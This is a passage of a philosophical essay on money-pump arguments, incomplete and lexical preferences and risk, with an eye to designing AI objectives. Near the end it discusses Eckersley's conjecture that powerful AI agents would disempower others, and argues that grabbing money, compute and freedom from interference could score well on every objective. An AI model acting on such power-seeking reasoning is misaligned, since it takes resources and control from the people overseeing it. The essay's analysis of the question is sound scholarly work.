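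The committee's ranking permits both trades but doesn't require either. Gustafsson agrees that this makes it a poor scheme for the trader, who might just end up having swapped one service for the other. He therefore builds a longer pump, using a principle of precaution. Roughly, one shouldn't pass up an option if doing so might lead to something worse than it and couldn't lead to anything better. Suppose the trader makes the following offers in order, and stops as soon as the committee accepts one:

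1. 10 hours of counselling
2. 9 hours of counselling
3. An interpreter for five days a week
4. An interpreter for four days a week

If the committee refuses every offer, it keeps its 11 hours of counselling. We assume that it can't compare any amount of counselling here with either interpreter, so it might accept or refuse the four-day interpreter. Refusing the five-day interpreter might therefore lead to the four-day one, which is worse, and couldn't lead to anything better than the five-day one. By the precaution principle, the committee would accept the five-day interpreter. If offered 9 hours, it would then be choosing between 9 hours and the five-day interpreter, and it might choose either. Refusing 10 hours might therefore lead to 9 hours and couldn't lead to anything better than 10, so the committee accepts 10 hours, although it could have kept 11.

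The precaution seems unnecessary, because the committee controls what happens later. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. In the short pump, a committee that has given up 11 hours will refuse 10 and keep the interpreter. In the long pump, it can safely refuse 10 hours, because it will then refuse 9 as well. It can accept the five-day interpreter, or refuse both interpreters and keep its 11 hours, and neither result is worse than what it started with.

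Thornley also proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows what is coming, looks ahead, and has a transitive "better than" relation. Suppose the agent can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z. It will take X if Y and Z are both worse. The policy would require a choice against the agent's preferences if, say, it ruled out Y for being worse than X and left only Z, which is worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X by transitivity, so the agent would have taken X instead of going on.

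*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns the idea into a formal rule, building on one from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015). At each point, the agent considers the plans its preferences currently allow and excludes any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent who looks ahead using this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when chance events intervene.

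Each refusal limits what such an agent can choose later, which raises the worry that it will gradually fill in the gaps in its preferences. Petersen responds with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean that it preferred hay, because it could just as well have gone to the water. Petersen also proves that some gaps always remain for agents who come across options they had never conceived of.

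Gustafsson had already considered policies of sticking to a plan so long as one doesn't prefer to abandon it. He would argue that when the trader offers the four-day interpreter, the five-day one is no longer available, so the committee may rationally ignore that loss and take the four-day one. But this shows at most that the committee may break its policy. If it keeps to the policy, it loses nothing, which is enough for someone designing an AI system, who can try to build the policy in. Whether rationality itself requires complete preferences is harder to settle, because it depends on whether past options may influence a present choice. Gustafsson's argument that they may not is weaker here than for circular rankings, because the committee never has to choose something it considers worse.

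Philosophers often use small changes, like the hour of counselling, to argue that a ranking is incomplete. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) similarly conclude that these arguments need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

### What happens to the other axioms

Gustafsson believes there are compelling money-pump arguments for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, and "almost" one for Continuity. But the argument for Transitivity assumes Completeness, the one for Independence assumes Completeness and Transitivity, and the one for Continuity assumes all three. Thornley concludes that if the argument for Completeness fails, money-pump arguments haven't established any of the axioms.

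That is true of the full axioms, but not of weaker versions. Gustafsson's arguments against circular rankings and against a certain kind of reversal don't use Completeness. To illustrate the reversal, suppose the medical program ranks full disclosure above partial disclosure, but ranks preparing partial disclosure above preparing full disclosure when the patient might move. It has already prepared partial disclosure, and a contractor offers to lock that message for $20. If the program declines and the patient stays, it will get a free chance to switch to full disclosure, which it would take. Declining therefore amounts to preparing full disclosure, which the program currently ranks lower, so it pays the $20. It could have kept the same message for free by declining both the lock and the later switch.

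A physician violates continuity if they would never accept any risk of death, however small, to completely cure a minor skin complaint. Suppose a treatment promises a complete cure with a one-in-a-million risk of death. If the physician would pay $20 to remove that risk, they would also pay $20 to remove a risk of one in a billion, or any smaller risk. An exploiter could therefore charge them $20 for a service that almost certainly makes no difference.

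But the physician's payment does remove a small risk. Gustafsson therefore needs a further principle, against paying a fixed amount when one is arbitrarily likely to get nothing for it. He concedes that this may be less plausible than the principle against paying for what one could have kept for free. People who put avoiding death above everything else would hardly be embarrassed to pay $20 to avoid a tiny risk of it.

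### From "can be represented as" to "ought to"

Thornley examined the "coherence theorems" that writers on AI safety have often cited as proof that an agent is open to exploitation unless it acts as if maximising expected utility, and found that none of them proves this. They include the vNM theorem, which isn't about exploitation. Money-pump arguments do try to show that an agent can be exploited, but they rest on substantive assumptions such as the precaution principle.

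Much of that literature is also about prediction. Harris's summary of a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales lists three claims that would let us predict how AI will behave: AI will avoid being exploited, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what agents that maximise expected utility will do. Even if all three were true, they would not show that such an agent acts rightly.

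In the discussion of Grilo's post, DiGiovanni separates two easily confused claims. One is that a person's preferences can be represented as maximising the expected value of some function. The other is that the person ought to maximise the expected amount of whatever they actually consider valuable. An example from Carlsmith's *On expected utility* (2022) shows the difference. Someone can save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves 10 lives on average, so a person who ought to maximise the expected number of lives saved should take it.

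The axioms don't require preferring a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people to saving one person for certain. If saving nobody has utility 0, saving one person 1 and saving 1,000 people 50, the gamble's expected utility is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, so the certain rescue is better. If saving 1,000 people instead has utility 1,000, the gamble's expected utility is 10, so the gamble is better. Both rankings obey all four axioms. Carlsmith favours the gamble, but he argues for it separately, because expected utility theory requires consistency but doesn't determine what is "worth it".

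Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, doubts that money pumps support expected utility as a general rule, for agents who may care about anything. A pump needs the same outcome to be available at different points in a series of trades. For a candidate who cares only about pay and prestige, getting the old contract back really is a return to the start. But suppose the hospital tells the patient about each change of plan. By the time it has gone from a visit to a letter to a phone call and back to a visit, it has broken its word several times. If the committee cares about that, the final visit is a different outcome from the original one, and the pump no longer works as described. (How finely we may distinguish outcomes is a further question.)

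Schwarz sketches a possible repair that starts with an agent who cares only about accumulating money. A decision rule that makes this agent lose money needlessly is a bad rule for it. If one general rule covers all agents, it must therefore agree with expected utility in this agent's case, and expected utility is plausibly the simplest rule that does. Schwarz presents the argument as unfinished. Because it starts from an agent with no interest in fairness or integrity, its support for expected utility is weakest for moral agents, who do care about such things.

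### When the agent is moral

An unselfish agent can still be exploited by a money pump. As Gustafsson points out, money has no special relationship to rationality, and the agent can lose anything it cares about. The hospital's $60 could have paid for dressings, and the lost hour of counselling would have helped someone who was grieving, so a moral agent has good reason to avoid such losses.

Losing money because of a moral ranking doesn't clearly show that the ranking is mistaken. Honest people lose money to liars, and a loving parent will pay a kidnapper. We might advise them to be more careful, but we wouldn't conclude that honesty or the child matters less than they thought. A money pump differs from the kidnapping because the parent gets the child back, while the pump's victim gets nothing. Still, if the objection were the lost money, its force would depend on how often a hospital meets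 traders who exploit its ranking. A hospital that met many of them could forbid its staff to pay for changes of plan and keep its moral ranking.

Gustafsson assumes that if certain preferences would force someone to be irrational in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. His argument therefore doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to meet the trader, and he says explicitly that it isn't meant to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects. To draw a conclusion about morality, one must also assume that a morally perfect agent prefers whatever is morally better and is never irrational. Someone who thinks that moral considerations can be inconsistent with one another might reject this.

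We hardly need the extra premise to object to circular rankings, though. If a committee can choose a visit, a phone call or a letter, and ranks each below one of the others, it has no best option, even with no trader around. That is a serious fault in a ranking that is supposed to guide action.

The committee choosing between a counsellor and an interpreter doesn't have this problem. It can fund either one, follow Thornley's policy, and never end up with less than it could have had. Because the policy already prevents a trader from cheating it out of an hour of counselling, the committee doesn't need to decide exactly how many hours the interpreter is worth to avoid that loss. The possibility that a trader might cheat it also isn't evidence about what an interpreter is worth.

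## What if two values cannot be ranked against each other?

The ethics committee that ranks neither the bereavement counsellor nor the interpreter above the other can stop a trader from cheating it, but it could still be wrong about the two services. Completeness requires that one be better or that they be exactly equally good, and a short argument suggests that neither is true.

### The small-improvement argument

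The argument has three premises:

1. Ten hours of counselling a week is neither better nor worse than the interpreter.
2. Eleven hours of counselling is better than ten.
3. Eleven hours of counselling is not better than the interpreter.

If ten hours and the interpreter were equally good, eleven hours would be better than the interpreter, which contradicts the third premise. So the two services aren't equally good, and by the first premise, neither is better than the other.

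The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the idea to work on preferences in the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce published a version he credited to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later applied it to value, using the example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist.

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, argues that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, never "full stop". The committee can easily compare the two services by cost, but the argument concerns how good they are morally, all things considered. Chang also separates incomparability from incommensurability, the lack of a common unit of value. One thing can be better than another even if no unit measures by how much.

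A missing unit is already a problem for the vNM theorem, though, because someone who can't say how big the steps between outcomes are can't rank every lottery over those outcomes.

### Five explanations

Raz accepted the argument's conclusion that the two options are incomparable, and held that no further fact about their value would settle the matter. He also thought that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz's explanation is that someone who sees companionship and money as comparable isn't capable of that kind of companionship. He didn't think the indignation shows that companionship is worth more, since people who give up company for pay needn't be acting against reason. Chang replies that incomparability is symmetric, but this attitude isn't. People who would never sell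 a friendship would gladly pay for one if they could, which suggests that they rank friendship higher. That seems right about friendship and money, but the committee has no such one-sided attitude to its two services.

Chang's own explanation is that two things can be on a par, which is a fourth way to compare besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". Her argument uses Mozart and Michelangelo, but it works for counselling too. The interpreter is clearly better than one minute of counselling a week, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks that a small change in only one respect, such as adding a minute of counselling, can't make a comparable pair incomparable. Adding minutes one at a time until there are ten hours of counselling must therefore leave it comparable with the interpreter. If neither option is then better and they aren't equally good, they must be on a par.

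This looks like the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. By the same reasoning, if the interpreter is better than some amount of counselling, adding one minute could never change that, so the interpreter would also be better than ten hours of counselling. Chang can't accept that, so she needs a reason to trust small steps in one case and not in the other. Parity also wouldn't satisfy Completeness, because the axiom requires that A ≽ B or B ≽ A, and neither holds if A and B are on a par.

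John Broome's explanation is that "better" is vague. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the question. Perhaps "better" has borderline cases too, so that either one service is better or the two are equally good, but it is indeterminate which of these is true. The first premise of the small-improvement argument would then not be determinately true. An advantage of this explanation is that everyone already accepts that some words are vague.

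Broome went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. He relied on a "collapsing principle", which Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) state roughly as follows in *The case for comparability*: if y isn't heavier than x, and it isn't determinately false that x is heavier than y, then x is heavier than y. (The same goes for "better" and other comparatives.) In their counterexample, a sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze isn't heavier than the statue, and it isn't determinately false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. So by Broome's principle, the statue is heavier. But the same reasoning shows that the original bronze plus the crown is heavier than the statue. Only some of the crown would then be part of the statue, which is absurd. Philosophers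 have proposed revised principles, but Broome's original argument fails. His view that these are cases of vagueness could still be correct.

Alternatively, the committee may not know which service is better. If two sealed envelopes contain unknown amounts of money, adding a penny to one doesn't show that it now contains more than the other, so ignorance can produce the same pattern as incomparability. But if someone has no more reason to expect a large sum in one envelope than in the other, the extra penny is a good reason to take the envelope that has it. The extra hour of counselling doesn't seem to settle the committee's choice in this way. Derek Parfit also denied that ignorance was the explanation. He thought that some comparisons are imprecise, and that someone who knew all the facts would know that they are.

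Dorr and colleagues use ordinary language to defend full comparability. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. If the papers were incomparable, the premise would be true and the conclusion false, so the inference would be invalid. The same inference seems valid for "funny", "beautiful" and even made-up adjectives, but it fails for many other relations. For example, if a carburettor isn't part of a computer, it doesn't follow that the computer is part of the carburettor.

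Dorr and colleagues conclude that comparability is part of the logic of comparatives, and that the apparent exceptions are borderline cases of vague words. A critic might say instead that people who compare two papers just assume they are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with conditionals. A teacher can say that even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, Taylor will only get an A−. Nobody would object that the teacher has no right to assume the papers can be compared when their strengths are so different.

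This is good evidence about the word "better", but it may not be enough for ethics. Dorr and colleagues accept that some phrases don't rank every pair. If Hilary is more interested than Logan in mathematics but less interested in physics, neither is at least as interested in every subject as the other. Dorr and colleagues don't count "at least as interested in every subject" as a genuine comparative. But "at least as good by every ethical principle" has the same form, and a committee could decide to be guided by that relation.

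*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) answers a set of arguments based on the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. This principle would rule out incomparability between a good thing and one that isn't good. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl use comparability to reach controversial conclusions about preference, credence and choice, and they acknowledge that opponents may treat these conclusions as further reasons to reject comparability.

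Vagueness is almost as serious a problem as incomparability for combining ethical principles into one utility function. If "morally better" is vague, Completeness is true, but several complete rankings fit the term equally well, and each has its own utility function. A designer who programs one of these functions into a machine has to choose it on grounds other than the meaning of "better". Only the ignorance explanation allows for a single correct function that we could discover.

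### The theorem without Completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves found it "very dubious" whether treating Completeness as valid is appropriate or even convenient, as quoted by McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's but drops the axiom.

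Aumann looked for a single function that gives A a higher expected utility than B whenever A is better than B. Such a function also assigns numbers to incomparable options, so one option can have a higher expected utility than another without being better. No one can therefore recover the ranking from the function alone.

The solution is to use several functions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that if a ranking satisfies the other standard axioms, there is a set U of utility functions such that

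A ≽ B if and only if, for every u in U, the expected value of u is at least as high under A as under B.

So A is better than B if A scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. A and B are equally good if they tie on every function. If A scores higher on one function and B on another, they are incomparable. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) point out in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* that the ranking is complete exactly when a single function is enough to represent it.

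Suppose the medical program's ethics committee agrees on each option's utility for honesty and for patient distress, and on using both scales without rescaling them, but can't agree on the weights. One function gives honesty a weight of 0.7 and distress 0.3, and the other reverses these weights.

| Option | Honesty-heavy function | Distress-heavy function |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0.70 | 0.30 |
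| Partial disclosure | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Silence | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Asking the day team | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Asking the night team | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Only three of the ten pairs of options can still be ranked. Partial disclosure is better than asking the day team, which is better than asking the night team, so partial disclosure is also better than asking the night team. Full disclosure and silence can't be ranked against each other or against any of the other three options.

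The committee can rank more of the options without agreeing on exact weights. Suppose it decides that honesty deserves at least half the weight, and replaces the distress-heavy function with one that weighs both principles equally. Under this function, partial disclosure scores 0.6, asking the day team 0.55, and the other three options 0.5 each. The committee can now rank eight of the ten pairs, and silence is worse than every other option. It still can't rank full disclosure against partial disclosure or against asking the day team.

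The original pair of functions also reproduces the small-improvement pattern. Suppose adding a leaflet raises partial disclosure's utility for honesty from 0.6 to 0.62. Its scores on the two functions rise to 0.614 and 0.606, so partial disclosure is better with the leaflet than without it. But full disclosure still scores higher on the honesty-heavy function, at 0.7, so full and partial disclosure remain incomparable. Partial disclosure would be better on both functions only if its utility for honesty rose above about 0.74. With a set of functions, a large improvement can therefore settle a comparison that a small one can't.

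Continuity needs a new formulation here. In its usual form, if asking the day team lies between partial disclosure and asking the night team, some mixture of the other two must be exactly as good as asking the day team. That mixture has about a 42% chance of partial disclosure on the honesty-heavy function and a 62.5% chance on the distress-heavy one, so no single mixture ties on both, even though the ranking has no abrupt jumps. Aumann's paper contains a version that avoids this problem. It requires Y to be at least as good as Z if every mixture of X and Y with some chance of X, however small, is better than Z. With finitely many outcomes, this condition, Independence and Transitivity are enough to guarantee a set of functions. McCarthy and colleagues proved that they aren't always enough with infinitely many.

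Different sets of utility functions can represent the same ranking. We can rescale each function, or add any weighted average of functions already in the set, without changing the ranking. If A scores at least as high as B on both the honesty-heavy and the distress-heavy function, it also does so on their average. Only the most extreme weightings affect the ranking.

Danan and colleagues proved a result about groups that also applies to merging principles. Suppose every individual has a complete vNM ranking, while society's ranking satisfies the Pareto condition and all the axioms except Completeness. Society's ranking may then leave some pairs of options unranked, and a set of weighted sums of the individuals' utilities represents it. The algebra is the same if we replace the individuals with honesty and distress. The conditions allow a range of weights, which may be so wide that one option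 is better than another only when no principle opposes it.

### Choosing when nothing is best

With the original two functions, the program has no best option. If a justified choice must be at least as good as every alternative, no choice is justified. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker rule, which he called maximisation, that permits any option unless another is better. Under this rule, the program may choose full disclosure, partial disclosure or silence, but it can't choose to ask either team, because partial disclosure is better than asking.

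A stricter rule would permit only options that score highest on at least one function in the set. This would rule out partial disclosure, which doesn't score highest on either function. But the average of the two functions gives partial disclosure 0.6, and full disclosure and silence 0.5 each. Adding this average to the set leaves the ranking unchanged, yet it makes partial disclosure permissible. The rule's results therefore depend on which functions someone happened to write down, unless the set includes all the averages.

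Raz had no objection to choosing between incomparable options, because there are good reasons for each. Chang thinks a choice between options on a par can be justified, but a choice between truly incomparable options can't. She adds that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one and thereby create a new reason to stick to it. A hospital seems to need some such commitment. Otherwise, Sen's rule would let the program tell one patient everything and tell the next, in exactly the same situation, nothing. The second patient could fairly ask why the hospital had treated the two of them differently.

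Risk creates a further puzzle, which Caspar Hare introduced in "Take the Sugar" (2010). Suppose a charity will fund one of the hospital's two services and toss a coin to decide which. The hospital must first sign one of these contracts:

| Contract | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 11 hours of counselling | Interpreter for five days a week |
| Basic | Interpreter for four days a week | 10 hours of counselling |

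Either contract gives the hospital an even chance of each service, but the generous one provides more of whichever service the hospital gets. Hare concludes that one should take the improved gamble, which here is the generous contract. Yet if the coin lands heads, the committee will be comparing 11 hours of counselling under the generous contract with a four-day interpreter under the basic one, and it considers neither better. If the coin lands tails, it will be comparing a five-day interpreter with 10 hours of counselling, and again it considers neither better. So the committee already knows that the generous contract won't give it a better result than the basic one, however the coin lands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still disagree about whether there is a reason to choose the improved gamble.

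Every utility function that values longer counselling and a longer interpreter service gives the generous contract a higher expected utility, so a set of such functions supports Hare's answer. But this can't settle the dispute, because the argument against Hare depends on which outcome goes with heads, and a lottery in the vNM framework consists only of outcomes and their probabilities.

### Should AI systems have incomplete objectives?

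In 2019, Peter Eckersley argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that designers of high-stakes AI systems should use such gaps. He started from population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes and levels of welfare. Gustaf Arrhenius and others had proved that no complete ranking of populations satisfies certain very plausible conditions.

The simplest theorem Eckersley discusses has four conditions. We can see how they conflict by giving people welfare levels, with 100 for a wonderful life and 1, 2 or 3 for a life barely worth living.

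- *Quality.* Some population in which everyone is at 100 is at least as good as any population in which everyone is at 3 or below.
- *Dominance addition.* Raising all these people to 101 and adding others at 1 doesn't make things worse.
- *Inequality aversion.* If the added group is large enough, putting everyone at 2 instead is at least as good.
- *Egalitarian dominance.* Raising everyone from 2 to 3 makes things better.

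The last three conditions imply that the final population, with everyone at 3, is better than the original one. But the quality condition implies that the original is at least as good as the final one, so no transitive ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

Eckersley thought this mattered for systems that allocate doctors' time or select military targets, because they trade off lives and welfare whether or not their designers intend it. In his view, learning the objective from people wouldn't help, because any complete ranking must violate one of the conditions, however the system learned it. He considered it irresponsible to give up one condition outright while people disagree so much about which should go, so he suggested leaving some comparisons undecided.

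His first theorem is that leaving only one comparison in such a cycle undecided is never enough. If we suspend judgment only on quality, the other three conditions still imply that the final population is better than the original, so the comparison isn't undecided. We have to suspend judgment on at least two conditions, such as quality and inequality aversion.

The second theorem concerns a system that assigns a probability to each comparison instead of a definite answer. If n conditions form a cycle, every complete ranking violates at least one of them. The probabilities of violation therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one condition must have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. With four conditions, that probability is at least 25%.

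Neither theorem determines what a system should do when it cannot decide which option is better. Eckersley suggests several responses, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, and looking for a clearly better option, but he admits that none is ideal. He also mentions treating undecided options as equally good, which the small-improvement argument gives us reason to avoid. If the system can estimate how likely each option is to be best, it could choose the most likely one when its lead is large enough, and otherwise ask for supervision. Eckersley's theorems treat all conditions as equally important and all violations as equally serious, and he left removing this simplification to later work.

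Eckersley also conjectured that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others. He conjectured that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of those objectives. This second conjecture seems doubtful. An agent with a set of utility functions is unable to rank two options only when the functions disagree about which is better. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any objective, so taking them from others could score higher on every function.

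The general proposal has become more plausible since Thornley and Petersen developed rules that protect agents with incomplete preferences from sure losses. A practical obstacle remains because most preference data records forced choices, and a system trained on them could learn a complete ranking that the people choosing never had.

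## What if one value must never be traded for another?

Someone may refuse to set an exchange rate between two values because they think no amount of the lower value could make up for any loss of the higher. John Rawls called this lexical priority, by analogy with a dictionary, where the second letter of a word affects its place only if the first letters match. Such a person may have a definite view about every pair of options, so their preferences can satisfy Completeness, but they conflict with Continuity.

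Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, finds lexical priority in many ethical theories. Kant appeared to hold that one may never lie, even to protect others from harm. Thomas Starkie, in an 1824 treatise on evidence, held that it is always wrong to deliberately convict an innocent person, however many guilty people one could convict in the process. In the standard example, many people think it would be wrong to take one innocent life to spare any number of people a mild headache. Judith Jarvis Thomson called this "obviously true", though Alastair Norcross has argued against it.

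### One death against any number of headaches

Let the utility of no harm be 0 and the utility of one death be −1. A headache lies between them, so Continuity requires that some risk of death be exactly as bad as a headache for certain. If that risk is one in a million, the headache has a utility of −0.000001. If every further headache is as bad as the first, a million headaches are as bad as one death, and a million and one are worse.

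A smaller risk only raises the number of headaches needed to equal a death. If the risk is one in a billion, it takes a billion headaches. As long as the risk isn't zero, some number of headaches outweighs the death, which contradicts lexical priority. So anyone who accepts lexical priority must either reject Continuity or deny that each additional headache is as bad as the first.

Defenders of Continuity reply that people accept tiny risks of death all the time. Smith quotes an example from Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson. Many people say they would never accept a risk of death to win $10, yet they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though a car might hit them.

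### Infinite disutility

Giving death a utility of minus infinity is a simple way to ensure that no number of headaches outweighs a life. It also gives every option with any chance of death the same expected utility, because minus infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still minus infinity. Smith describes a doctor choosing among three medicines for a patient who will die without treatment. All three would cure the disease, but their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. Each medicine has an expected utility of minus infinity, and so does giving the patient nothing.

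Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, calls this the Permissiveness Problem. Other philosophers had thought that infinite disutility would leave the doctor paralysed, with every option forbidden. But expected utility theory permits any option that no other option beats, and here all four tie. The doctor may therefore let the patient die. Two deaths also come out no worse than one. (A similar problem arises for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, if one of the theories puts infinite value at stake.)

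### Counting deaths before headaches

Von Neumann and Morgenstern mentioned another possibility, which the mathematician Melvin Hausner developed in 1954. If a ranking satisfies the other axioms but not Continuity, we can represent it by giving each outcome a list of numbers instead of a single one. A death might be (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). We compare two options by calculating the expected value of each position in the list. The option with the higher expected value in the first position is better, and the second position matters only if the options tie in the first.

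| Option | Chance of death | Infinite disutility | Lexicographic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No medicine | 1 | −∞ | (−1, 0) |
| Riskiest medicine | 0.2 | −∞ | (−0.2, 0) |
| Safer medicine | 0.01 | −∞ | (−0.01, 0) |
| Safest medicine | 0.00000001 | −∞ | (−0.00000001, 0) |

The doctor must now give the safest medicine, which is clearly right. Any number of headaches is also better than a death, so a million headaches and no deaths, (0, −1,000,000), ranks above one death and no headaches, (−1, 0).

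These lists don't imply that a death is infinitely many times as bad as a headache, because they don't determine how many headaches a death is worth. We could write a death as (−1, −500) and leave a headache at (0, −1) without changing any comparison. The second numbers matter only when two options tie on deaths, and then the change lowers both by the same amount.

Unfortunately, ranking options by these lists also rules out ordinary activities. Suppose a friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers carries a one in 100 million (0.00000001) risk of killing someone. (Smith's paper mistakenly calls this one in 10 million.) Driving has an expected utility of (−0.00000001, 0) and staying at home has (0, −1), so one must stay at home, even if the painkillers were for a whole town.

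Some critics conclude that if one value has strict priority over another, the lower value will almost never affect a decision. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must put preventing harm to humans above obeying orders. If that priority were strict, a robot would hardly ever have reason to obey, since some minute difference in the risk of harm would nearly always decide what it should do. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* reaches a similar conclusion about someone who cares a little about the colour of their socks and incomparably more about immortality. Sock colour could decide a choice only if the person knew that they couldn't tell which option was better for immortality. Otherwise, they should keep thinking about immortality. The post's most plausible case is someone choosing which of two online sock auctions to bid in when both are about to close. In nearly every other choice,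 an ordinary vNM utility function for the higher value gives the same answer as the strict ranking.

This makes lexical priority almost useless for combining principles, though not incoherent. A hospital that gave preventing deaths lexical priority over treating headaches would spend nothing on headaches as long as more spending could reduce anyone's risk of death.

### Ignoring very small risks

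The lower value would matter more often if we could treat tiny risks as zero. In Lee-Stronach's example, an official is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Passengers would enjoy the higher speed, but pedestrians might die, and the official believes that no amount of enjoyment could justify a death. Raising the limit would almost certainly make pedestrians more careful, but there is a 0.001 chance that they would be careless instead, which would score −1,000 for safety. If the limit stays as it is, there is a 0.45 chance of carelessness, which would score −2 for safety. Passengers' satisfaction is 1 with the higher limit and −1 without it.

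Raising the limit therefore has an expected utility of (−1, 1), and keeping it has (−0.9, −1), so keeping it ranks higher lexicographically. Lee-Stronach has the official ignore any possibility that is less than 1/99 as likely as the most likely one. The possibility of careless pedestrians under the higher limit falls below this threshold, so raising the limit now has an expected utility of (0, 1) and ranks above keeping it.

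The example is more worrying than Lee-Stronach's discussion suggests. Safety is supposed to come first, and raising the limit was worse for safety when every risk was counted. All the expected harm from the higher limit came from a small chance of a very large disaster. The threshold removed that chance from the calculation, which goes further than letting passengers' enjoyment break a near-tie.

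Lee-Stronach justifies the threshold on the grounds that thought is limited. An official who investigated every remote possibility would make slower and worse decisions about safety, so the best threshold is whichever one protects safety best when followed as a rule. Critics of lexical priority argue from the same limit that if a value is worth any thought, it is worth trading for other things, because one could have spent that thought on them. Lee-Stronach can answer that a rule for rationing attention may itself serve the higher value. But such a rule doesn't excuse the driver, who has already noticed the risk of a crash.

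Lee-Stronach also concedes that a more capable agent might handle extremely small probabilities without difficulty, and the original problem would then return. This matters for machines because, as Lazar points out in *Duty and Doubt*, artificial agents can gather and process much more information than people can, at least within a narrow field. As a system gets better at estimating small risks, limited attention becomes a weaker reason for it to ignore them.

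Smith gives a different justification, which would apply even to an ideal agent. On this view, a headache matters morally once we have taken appropriate precautions against loss of life, and those precautions needn't remove every risk. This fits how people think about driving. But it requires an account of which risks one may ignore, and a fixed probability cutoff is a poor one.

### The two skiers

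Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised the best-known difficulty in 2006, with a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. According to the marksman's moral theory, one ought to shoot a skier who is trying to kill people, but must never shoot one who is oblivious. The marksman can't tell whether either skier is trying to kill people.

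Suppose the theory permits a shot if the risk of killing an innocent person is below 0.1. Each skier has a 0.06 chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The marksman may therefore shoot either skier. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − (1 − 0.06)² = 0.1164,

so the marksman may not shoot both. If we reply that each shot should be judged separately, we can give the marksman a single bullet that would pass through both skiers. It is hard to believe that two bullets are permissible and one is not.

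David Enoch and two colleagues suggested applying the limit to each potential victim. Neither skier faces a risk above 0.06, so the marksman may shoot both, with any number of bullets. Michael Huemer, who argued in 2010 that no theory with lexical priorities can handle risk adequately, objected that this permits too much. With a limit of 0.1, one could expose 100 people to a 0.09 risk of death each, killing nine on average, but couldn't expose a single person to a risk of 0.11.

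Lee-Stronach's answer is that the puzzle leaves out something the moral theory has to supply. We can describe the marksman's situation in either of these ways:

| Description | Possibilities and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| Skier by skier | Both guilty 0.8836; only the first innocent 0.0564; only the second innocent 0.0564; both innocent 0.0036 |
| Overall | Both guilty 0.8836; at least one innocent 0.1164 |

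Suppose the marksman ignores any possibility less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one, which makes the cutoff about 0.088. On the skier-by-skier description, every possibility with an innocent skier falls below the cutoff, so the marksman may shoot both. On the overall description, the marksman must still count the risk of killing an innocent person. Lee-Stronach thinks a theory should settle which description to use by specifying whether what matters is the risk to particular people or the chance that someone or other will be harmed. Fairness may favour looking at the risk to particular people, but for a nuclear disaster that threatens everyone equally, the chance that someone will be harmed may be all that matters.

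That demand is reasonable, but Smith shows that which risks may be ignored then depends on how the outcomes are described. Imagine a pile of 100 million identical pills, ten of them poison and the rest painkillers. (Smith's pile has 10 million, which doesn't match his probabilities.) Someone wants to give a pill to a friend with a headache, and may ignore risks below one in 50 million. If "the friend gets a poison pill" is one outcome, its probability is one in 10 million, which is too high to ignore. If each poison pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 100 million, and the person may ignore all ten.

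If we count two outcomes as the same whenever they are equally bad, handing over a pill can become permissible because more lives are at stake. Suppose one of the poison pills would cause one death, another two, another three, and so on. These would all be different outcomes, each improbable enough to ignore. If we instead describe outcomes as finely as possible, the painkillers become separate outcomes too. All 100 million possibilities then fall below the threshold, leaving nothing from which to calculate an expected utility. Lee-Stronach's version avoids this last result because it always keeps the most likely possibility, but a finer description can still change which acts it permits.

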